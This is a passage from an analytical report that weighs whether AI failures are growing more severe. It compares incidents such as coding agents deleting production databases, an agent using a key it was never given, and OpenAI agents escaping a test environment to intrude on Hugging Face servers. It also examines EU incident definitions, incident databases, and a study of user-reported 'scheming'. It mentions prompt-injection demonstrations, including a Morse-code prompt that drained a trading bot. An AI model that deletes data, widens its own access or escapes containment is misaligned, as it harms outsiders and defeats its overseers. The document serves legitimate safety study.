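| Gemini CLI, Jul 2025 | No check between commands | Loss of some experimental files | None known | User | Apparently not | The gap between two commands | Not known |
| Kiro, Dec 2025 | High, according to unnamed staff | 13 hours without a billing tool | Unclear | Amazon's customers in part of China | Yes | Unknown | Required peer review for live systems |
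| OpenClaw, Feb 2026 | High: it acted without the approval she required | Emails in the trash | Loss of more of the inbox | User | Probably, for 30 days | Minutes | Added stop phrases |
| Cursor and PocketOS, Apr 2026 | High; approval setting unknown | About two days of disruption | Permanent loss of three months of bookings | Rental companies and their customers | Yes, apparently in full | None after the request | Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours |
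| Anthropic's tests, from Apr 2026 | High | Access to three organizations; malicious package ran on 15 systems | More damage in one case, where the model stopped | Outsiders | Partly | Unknown | Halted outside hacking tests, paused some training |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Jul 2026 | High: about 700 agents | Intrusion into 41 servers, theft of four private repositories | Exposure of more customer data | Outsiders | Partly | Days, plus earlier warnings | Locked away one model, paused some training |
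| AISI's tests, Jul 2026 | High | None found | Malicious code in a public project | Outsiders | Mostly | Three days | Stopped the runs, halted the tests |

Realized harm doesn't rise steadily down the table. The two deaths are among the early cases, and both involved systems that could only converse with users. Who is affected changes much more. The five earlier cases affected only users, their families and their companies, but in five of the six cases from December 2025 onward, the failure affected people or organizations that had never used the system.

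### Which cases count as "serious incidents"

Comparing a death with a deleted database is easier with a yardstick that somebody wrote for another purpose. The EU's AI Act has one. In the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that results, even indirectly, in one of four outcomes:

- (a) someone dies or suffers "serious harm" to their health
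- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both "serious and irreversible"
- (c) somebody breaches EU law that is "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- (d) "serious harm to property or the environment"

Autonomy plays no part in the definition, so it doesn't rate agents' failures as worse by construction.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to interpret these outcomes. A failure counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. Psychological illness is serious when it prevents someone from doing significant parts of daily life. Lost records make a disruption of infrastructure irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them. Rights infringements count only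 if they occur on a large scale.

The Commission wrote that draft for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU has postponed the duties on these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of the products in the table probably aren't high-risk systems, and several of the failures happened outside the EU. The verdicts below are therefore judgments of severity and don't imply that anyone broke the law.

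| Case | Closest outcome | Does it plausibly qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | (a) | No: a sleepless night isn't a serious illness |
| Character.AI | (a) | Yes, if the chatbot probably contributed to the death |
| Big sis Billie | (a) | Yes, by indirect causation |
| Replit | (d) | No: the records came back |
| Gemini CLI | (d) | Doubtful: a permanent loss of very little |
| Kiro | (b) | No: the service came back |
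| OpenClaw | (d) | No |
| PocketOS | (d) | Probably not, but only because a copy survived |
| Anthropic's tests | (c) or (d) | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | (c) or (d) | Unclear |
| AISI's tests | None | No: a near miss |

The chatbot deaths fit the definition better than any of the five failures of agent products, and Thongbue Wongbandue's death is the clearest case. Without the chatbot's invitation he would not have been hurrying for that train, so his death would not have happened "in its concrete form", as the Commission puts it. He was also using the chatbot as Meta intended. Meta could still argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the Commission describes a malfunction as a system not performing as intended, and Meta's own standards let its chatbots claim to be real people. A definition that excluded harm from a product working as designed would leave out one of the two deaths in the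 table.

Sewell Setzer's case depends on evidence that no court has weighed. But the draft's test is only whether a failure was "likely to be causal", which is probably easier to show than liability at a trial.

The agent incidents present the opposite difficulty. The commands show quite clearly that Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database, but the harm was probably too small or too temporary to qualify. The property test is also awkward to apply to Anuraag Gupta's files. Under the draft, damage is serious when property can no longer serve its purpose, and it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Because 5% is a proportion, destroying something nearly worthless could meet this threshold, although the Commission also wants the scale and monetary value of the harm taken into account.

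### The intrusions and the limits of the definition

The 2026 intrusions don't fit the four outcomes well, because theft of confidential data need not damage property or infringe many people's rights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models, fits them much better. Companies that sign it agree to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that their model was involved. The intrusion at Hugging Face would clearly meet that description, and at least some of Anthropic's cases probably would too. The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and AISI's tests fit that definition well.

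Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers think the Act's research exemption exempts testing. But a Commission official said the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market (Hardwareluxx, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*). The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was still questioning them in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The agent incidents with the strongest claim to be serious may therefore fall outside the law because they happened during testing, which is also why they may not count as failures of deployed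 systems.

The definition also works best when one system does one harmful thing. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticize the Commission's draft for assuming this. On the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, an average of fewer than five each (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). The moderators could face a serious nuisance even if no single agent did much.

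### The case for escalation

The best argument that failures are becoming more severe is based on who suffers the losses and whether they can do anything about them. It does not require each loss to be larger than the last.

When an AI failure harms outsiders instead of users, the people harmed can't decline the risk, and the people who choose the safeguards no longer bear all the harm from weak ones. Bing's testers could stop using Bing, and Lemkin could have kept his own copy of his data. A person collecting a rental car in April 2026 had no similar way to protect herself, because she didn't know an AI agent had any connection with her booking. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

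People also have less chance to intervene. A Bing user saw each reply before sending the next message. Summer Yue had minutes and had to run to another computer, and Crane had no time. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted days, but a long window helps little if the operator isn't watching, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

Some actions are irreversible. Railway could restore a deleted disk because a copy existed. Hugging Face can replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it has to trust OpenAI to delete the copies of its private code.

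A careful deployer can keep severity low by limiting an agent's permissions, as long as the agent cannot extend its own access. Cursor's agent found a key that Crane never meant to give it, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An agent that extends its access can cause far larger losses than its deployer planned for, which makes the worst possible outcome worse even if the typical outcome stays mild.

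### The case against

The evidence for escalation is much weaker if the comparison includes only harm that people actually suffered while using AI products. Replit's and Railway's customers got their data back, and Amazon's billing tool came back online. Gupta's loss was permanent but small. The exception may be the database that Claude Opus 5 reportedly destroyed in July 2026. Backups only partly restored it, but too little is known about the case to include it in the table. The recoveries weren't pure luck, because companies keep backups to guard against the mistaken deletions that people and software have always made.

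Three of the 2026 cases were tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse such tasks. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling the models "rogue" because she thinks the word hides the difference between autonomy and a badly designed reward on a task that people had assigned. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported data loss "fairly benign", but he wrote that in July, before OpenAI published its fuller account of the servers and passwords involved. The table's other 2026 cases involved an inbox and a reservation system, and both were probably recoverable.

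The worst human harm, Setzer's death, came from conversation and occurred more than two years before the PocketOS deletion. One possible reason that deletions appear in the record only from 2025 is that few people in 2023 were using AI tools that could delete a database. The deletions show that a new kind of failure has become possible, but not that failures in general have become more severe.

Failures appear to be becoming more severe in their reach and worst plausible outcome, but not in the harm they have caused. Excluding the tests is reasonable when counting harm from products, but it gives less reassurance about future incidents. OpenAI described only one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion as a prerelease model. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part with its refusals reduced, so the public's protection depends partly on those refusals continuing to work.

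### What operators tolerated

The AI Act also defines two strong responses. A recall disables a system that customers already have or takes it out of service. A withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. By the Act's definition, no operator in the table is known to have recalled a product.

Their responses otherwise differed a good deal. Replit, Railway and OpenClaw changed their software to make at least some of the failures less likely to recur, and Amazon changed who must approve access. Those are sensible reactions to faults with a known fix. If a read-only connection stops an agent from deleting live records, there is little reason to withdraw the whole product. Microsoft later relaxed its restriction on Bing, and Meta's rule changes protected children, not adults like Wongbandue.

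The laboratories took the strongest measures, although most of what they stopped was testing and training. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a withdrawal in 2026, because it kept a planned product from customers. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the business professor Chris Parker compares AI incidents with product recalls, in which companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators can't see. The Astra decision fits that comparison because it was based on OpenAI's internal tests.

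If companies were becoming more tolerant of failures, it should take a more severe failure to make them withdraw a system. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 over racist posts, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over test results. Neither decision followed a death or a major loss, so the two cases are no evidence that the threshold for withdrawal has risen. Products linked to deaths stayed in service in the years between. Severity therefore seems to have been a poor predictor of withdrawal, perhaps because companies dispute responsibility for a death more readily than for an offensive post that everyone can read.

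Microsoft withdrew Tay but kept Bing running after another episode of offensive text, which does suggest more tolerance. But Tay posted in public on Twitter, while Bing's replies went to one tester at a time, and Microsoft had a much more valuable product to protect in 2023. Two decisions by one company are too few to separate these explanations.

Disclosure also varied. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July cases before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report on the German wiki. But it filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security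 incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Tougher reporting rules might not produce a fuller record if companies expect to be punished for reporting. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice quoted by Buie-Moltz, thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for that reason.

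### Why famous cases cannot settle the trend

All eleven cases became well known because they were striking in some way. In one, a chatbot told a reporter it loved them, and in another, an agent confessed to a catastrophe. Ordinary failures, which would show whether the typical incident is getting worse, were unlikely to make it into the table.

What counts as a striking failure also changes from year to year. If failures of every severity were as common in 2026 as in 2023, but journalists had lost interest in rude chatbots, the famous failures of 2026 would be worse than those of 2023 even though the systems had not changed. Something like this has probably happened, since a chatbot that argued about the date would be unlikely to make international news now.

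The pool of possible cases is also large. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behavior by leading AI laboratories' products. Many may be trivial, but anyone choosing eleven from so many could make severity appear to rise, fall or stay the same.

Companies also decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three cases by going back through more than 140,000 test runs. That is about one case in 47,000 runs. If another laboratory had the same failure rate but never searched its records, it would appear to have had no incidents.

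The incidents were selected partly for their severity, and no statistical test can correct for that. Adding more famous cases would not make the table more representative.

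## What public incident databases record about severity and autonomy

Incident databases contain hundreds of cases, including dull, little-known ones, so they should give a fairer picture than eleven famous stories, though their entries still depend on what journalists and researchers publish. A large share of the entries in the best-known database describe people using AI to cheat or abuse others, which isn't a failure of the AI system. The collections that focus on agents contain very little about how severe each failure was.

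### How the AI Incident Database grows

The AI Incident Database, which has entries on several of the cases above, aims to index harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors combine all the reports about one event into a single numbered incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes one of the editors, Daniel Atherton, on the limits of this method. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of the resulting articles. Every incident also counts once, whatever its size, so the PocketOS deletion counts the same as a fake advertisement for a joint-pain product in Bulgaria.

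Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. These totals keep changing as editors add older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). TechRound reports that the news outlet Cybernews counted 346 incidents in 2025.

There is no settled total for 2026, but the incident numbers give a rough idea. The newest entry at the end of January was number 1361, according to the quarterly review series *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November the newest on the home page was number 1828. If the numbering has no gaps, editors created 467 entries in nine and a half months. The pace increased, with 109 entries from February to April, 148 from May to July and 210 in the next three and a half months.

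Of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch, 47 (39%) concern events from before 2026, including one from 2020. At least 15 of the batch's 148 entries are about Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated media around an election and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens.

Press attention can also grow without any change in the systems. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. OECD (2025), whose incident monitor groups news articles automatically, reports that coverage of incidents was growing but had fallen as a share of all AI news. This shows that the number of incidents in the press can rise simply because the press is writing more about AI. The share isn't a failure rate, because AI news also covers product launches and share prices.

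### How the MIT tracker scores severity

The AI Incident Database has no general severity score. The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Repository, adds one by having a language model rate every entry. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the tool that he built works:

1. A model reads all the reports on an incident, summarizes them, lists the harms and sorts the incident by type of risk.
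2. In a separate request, a model rates how severe each listed harm was. It receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings.

That separation makes sense because a dramatic article about an agent's "confession" might otherwise raise the score for a modest loss. The tool also briefly explains each rating so a person can check it.

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to property and privacy infringement. Mylius does not claim that scores are comparable across kinds of harm, so a 4 for financial loss cannot be treated as equivalent to a 4 for physical harm. Yet one of the tracker's ready-made charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category. That chart could change from year to year because the mix of harms changed, even if fraud and injuries were each as severe as before.

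The charts in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* let users count incidents by year and severity, but its written commentary contains only one conclusion about severity over time. It states that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. The commentary gives no reason, though sexual deepfakes could explain much of the increase. The tracker has only one incident of direct environmental damage rated above negligible.

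The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" category rose each year from 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. This doesn't show that incidents became more severe, because the category describes how risky or objectionable a use of AI is in law, not how much damage a particular incident did.

### How far anyone has checked the scores

Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small validation study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents, then discussed them and reached a consensus. The researchers compared eight language models' ratings with that consensus.

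They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a near miss more leniently than a wide disagreement:

**κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)**

O(i, j) is the share of cases in which one rater gave a score of i and the other a score of j. E(i, j) is the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater used each score. Because the formula squares the gap between the two scores, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

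On severity, the two human experts had an agreement score of 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". Several models matched or beat that score, so they did about as well as the experts, but this is a low bar because the experts agreed so little with each other. The comparison also seems to favor the models, because they were scored against a consensus, which usually contains fewer of one person's odd judgments, while each human was scored against another individual.

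Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions. Random rating errors would largely cancel out over hundreds of incidents, so a large trend in severity would still show. Errors that depend on how journalists write would be a bigger problem, because press coverage of AI has changed a great deal since 2021. The project plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database with a newer model, so scores for past years may change.

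### Misuse is not misbehavior

The AI Incident Database includes deepfake scams, in which the AI system does what a malicious user wants. One recent entry concerns a Taiwanese ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). That is far more than any deletion by a coding agent is known to have cost. Including such scams in a severity chart would make it rise even if no AI system had failed.

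Misuse makes up a large part of the record. TechRound reports that Cybernews counted 179 deepfake cases among the 346 entries for 2025 (about 52%). The MIT AI Risk Repository attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. It also finds that the share of incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to AI systems lacking capability or robustness fell.

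Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, and that all incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That rate and Stanford HAI's totals together imply that all incidents grew about three and a half times between 2022 and 2025, so the malicious share would have more than doubled. None of these sources divides the 129-incident increase in 2025 into misuse and malfunction, but misuse probably accounts for much of it.

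Atherton's roundups show the same pattern in the newest entries, though the groups overlap a little and reflect what editors were researching.

| Type of incident | Feb–Apr 2026 | May–Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 |
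| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Agents and workflow software | 7 | 11, including cyberattacks |
| Cyberattacks and other hostile use | 5 | In the row above |
| Everything else | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

The top three rows are mostly misuse and make up 45% of the first batch and 43% of the second. Agents account for only 6% or 7% of each batch. Judging by their titles, at least six of the 11 agent entries in the second batch involve an attacker or a scammer. In one, somebody used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

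Atherton noticed an increase in agent failures from February to April, but the seven entries vary widely. They include a Claude Code agent that reportedly deleted a company's production infrastructure, including its database and backups, and an agent that completed a programming task meant as practice for a newcomer. With so few entries, adding or removing one serious case could reverse any trend in average severity. The database's overall growth is therefore almost no evidence of whether agents are failing more severely.

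### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which leaves out deepfakes and disputes over training data and requires each case to involve something specific to agents, such as the use of tools. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 5, 2026. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

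The registry separates realized harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Kumar and colleagues count this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. They count the Replit deletion as realized harm.

They also assign each event one of four levels of autonomy, based on what the system did rather than how its maker advertised it. An assistant acts within an exchange that a user started. An approval-gated system needs approval before any consequential action. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several destructive commands without approval, but within a task Lemkin had given it. Their example of a fully autonomous system is a 2022 bot that kept choosing and posting text with no human check.

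Kumar and colleagues look at the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Realized harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This looks like good evidence that autonomy makes failures more harmful.

The pattern depends heavily on how the events became public. The table gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total in each group.

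| How the event came to light | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
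| **All records** | **7 of 83 (8%)** | **2 of 25 (8%)** | **40 of 169 (24%)** | **32 of 59 (54%)** |
| Share of records from real attacks or failures | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

Attacks and failures in real use nearly always did harm, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. Researchers who report a weakness responsibly are trying to get it fixed before it harms anyone. The share of records with realized harm therefore closely follows the share that came from real attacks or failures (last row). Assistants look safe partly because 76 of the 83 records about them came from security researchers.

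A few prolific researchers can substantially change the share of records with realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

### Giving every level the same mix of disclosures

Standardization shows what each group's share would be if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. For each route, it multiplies the group's own rate of realized harm by the route's share of a common reference mix, then adds the results:

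**standardized share = Σ (route's share of the reference mix × group's rate for that route)**

Kumar and colleagues use the whole catalog as the reference mix. It has 110 attacks or attempts in real use, 92 failures with no attacker, 199 responsible disclosures and 86 research demonstrations. Applying that mix to the fully autonomous column of the table gives

(110/487 × 17/17) + (92/487 × 13/16) + (199/487 × 1/20) + (86/487 × 1/6) ≈ 43%

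The same calculation for the other columns gives much smaller differences than those between the raw shares. Kumar and colleagues' figures differ slightly because their standardized shares cover all 487 records, not just the 336 in the table.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share, 336 records | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Standardized, same 336 records | 35% | 41% | 33% | 43% |
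| Standardized, all 487 records | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

The steep rise disappears in the standardized figures. Fully autonomous systems still have the highest share, but only by a few points, and semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest. The standardized figures are also fragile because they rest on small numbers. The 41% for approval-gated systems among the 336 records depends on two incidents, and it would be 19% if the one attack in that column had done no harm.

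The registry is compatible with a large effect of autonomy on harm and also with none. If fully autonomous agents cause more failures in real use because nobody is checking them, more of their records would come from failures and fewer from research. Standardizing for that mix would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to reveal. Kumar and colleagues say that their adjustment isn't causal.

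The row for failures with no attacker is the closest to deployed misbehavior, but it is little help in judging whether severity rises with autonomy. Harm occurred in 34 of its 38 records, and the harm rate is slightly lower for fully autonomous systems than for assistants. Failures that hurt nobody rarely become public, so nearly all the failures in the registry caused harm, regardless of how autonomous the system was.

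### What a yes-or-no field leaves out

The registry's field for realized harm has only two values, so even a perfect comparison of realized harm would not measure severity. Kumar and colleagues describe the Replit deletion as having "caused real data loss", although Lemkin got his data back about a day later. The registry gives this deletion the same value as a failure with permanent effects. If fully autonomous agents did ten times as much damage per failure as assistants, the field would not show it.

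The registry has fields for reversibility and financial loss, but the sources so rarely report either that Kumar and colleagues exclude both from their analysis. They have no information on tool access for any of the 487 records, or on how safeguards performed in 390 of them. The missing information would help separate the effect of autonomy from that of permissions, which were hard to tell apart in the PocketOS and Kiro cases.

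The autonomy labels may also be unreliable. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person, who could see the existing labels, reviewed every record. Kumar and colleagues therefore have no measure of how often two people would independently choose the same level. They caution against using the registry to rank vendors, estimate how common failures are, or make causal claims about autonomy.

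The live version of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* lets anyone filter records by autonomy and by how the incidents came to light. A reader who uses only the autonomy filter could easily mistake the rise from 8% to 54% for a measure of risk.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what forms failures take at different levels of autonomy but did not score their severity. They combined 1,505 records from the AI Incident Database with 2,249 from AIAAIC, a similar repository that also includes controversies. Searches for product names, tags and title words found 979 records, including 29 duplicates. They checked the remaining 950 against the original reports and excluded 255 in which the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise between an agent and the people around it.

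That left 695 incidents, of which they coded 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high. Most cases have low autonomy because their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In low-autonomy cases, a user takes part in each of the system's contributions. In high-autonomy cases, the system leads while the user delegates, approves or watches.

The corpus is far from complete. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AI Incident Database records with "agent" in the title, and only six incidents appeared in both. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

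Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on the autonomy band, with a kappa of 0.95. The two reviewers in the MIT pilot reached only 0.31 on severity. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since choosing between two bands is easier than scoring ten kinds of harm, but they suggest that severity is harder to record reliably than autonomy.

### The same failures in different forms

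Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 modes, and an incident can involve more than one. The percentages below are shares of the incidents in each band.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether the user is dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unclear where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
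| User can't easily pause or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Agent goes beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Error is visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Behavior drifts over time | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
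| Old permissions spread to new uses | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Unhealthy dependence | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy, so more autonomy didn't produce a wholly new kind of failure in this corpus. Wang and colleagues found that the same failure takes a different form as autonomy increases. The problem is usually a piece of text or an image at low autonomy, but at high autonomy it is often an action the agent has already taken.

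An agent's actions can be harder to reverse than a chatbot's false statements. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft could in principle correct the text, though its removal of the claims lasted only three days. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted the contents of an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The false claims about the journalist may well have done more harm, even though they were easier to correct in principle.

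Undetected errors can also spread further when an agent repeats them across many products. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. By contrast, when the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report containing invented references, at a cost of A$440,000, the errors were in a single document that somebody could check and withdraw. An outside academic spotted them after publication.

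An agent that does more than requested can affect people who never asked it for anything. In a low-autonomy case, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked it to make her photo look more professional. In a high-autonomy case, an agent built on OpenClaw published a post accusing a volunteer of discrimination after he rejected its code.

The table gives only weak support for the idea that autonomy makes failures harder to undo. Nobody could repair the failure in 8% of high-autonomy incidents and 5% of low-autonomy ones. The difference is small, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative size of their counts. The gap in whether anybody had time to intervene is much larger, but it partly reflects how they coded autonomy.

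Both bands include deaths. Besides Sewell Setzer, the low band includes a Belgian man who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot for six weeks. The high band includes a Tesla driver who died with Autopilot engaged. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was running.

### What its authors say the study can't show

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their high-autonomy cases are mostly newer, and that the finding about the 12 modes partly reflects how they built the list. They started from a corpus of mostly low-autonomy cases, and might have divided the failures differently if it had included more autonomous agents. They also left out failures that happen entirely among agents, so their categories are a poor guide to events like those on OpenAI's message board, except where the consequences reached people.

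The study also repeats mistakes from the reports it relies on. Wang and colleagues write that OpenClaw "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails, but she could probably have restored them from the trash. This was a detailed study of one of the best-documented agent failures, so coders who classify obscure incidents from short news stories will probably get reversibility wrong more often.

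### Whether the datasets can be joined

No public dataset records both severity and autonomy well enough to show how one changes with the other.

| Dataset | What it has on severity | What it has on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker | A model's score for each kind of harm, with only fair agreement between human reviewers | No level in the tracker; an optional three-level field in the database |
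| Agent Incident Registry | Yes or no | Four levels, with no independent check |
| Carnegie Mellon corpus | No score | Two bands, with very high agreement between coders |

The most promising approach would be to link the MIT tracker to Wang and colleagues' data through the incident numbers they share. A researcher could then match each incident's severity score from the tracker to its Carnegie Mellon autonomy band, if the codes for each incident are available. At most 309 incidents would qualify, because Wang and colleagues had that many candidates from the AI Incident Database before exclusions. The researcher would also have to exclude incidents of hostile use, as well as those involving self-driving cars if the question is about software agents.

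The result would be noisy severity scores for failures that reached the press, grouped into two coarse levels of autonomy. A difference of several points between the levels might be detectable despite these problems, but it could be due to newer agents or access to more valuable data rather than greater autonomy. It also could not show whether harm per use was rising, because none of these datasets counts the uses in which nothing went wrong.

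## Misbehavior reported by users on X, October 2025 to March 2026

Newspapers don't cover most failures of coding agents, but users often post them on X with a screenshot. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research organization, searched X for such posts with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 separate incidents in five months, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. This count is good evidence that reports became more frequent, but it shows very little about whether the incidents became more severe. Mylius also built the severity tool behind the MIT tracker.

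They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly disobeying an instruction or concealing something for no clear purpose, so most of their 698 incidents need not meet that definition. The incidents therefore overlap a good deal with misbehavior by deployed systems. But they tried to exclude ordinary mistakes, so they probably would not have counted the loss of Anuraag Gupta's files, which resulted from a failed command that the agent never checked.

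### From 3.39 million posts to 698 incidents

The search had four stages:

1. The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehavior ("bypass") or alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. That left 183,420.
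3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The last stage matters because a few stories spread very widely. For example, 112 of the 895 posts are about Summer Yue's inbox. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days, if their wording overlapped slightly. This produced 690 groups. A final review of every group with three or more posts raised the total to 698, mainly by splitting groups that the software had wrongly joined. In one case, the software had combined reports from six users who had each lost different data to Claude. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6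 as the tool used for it.

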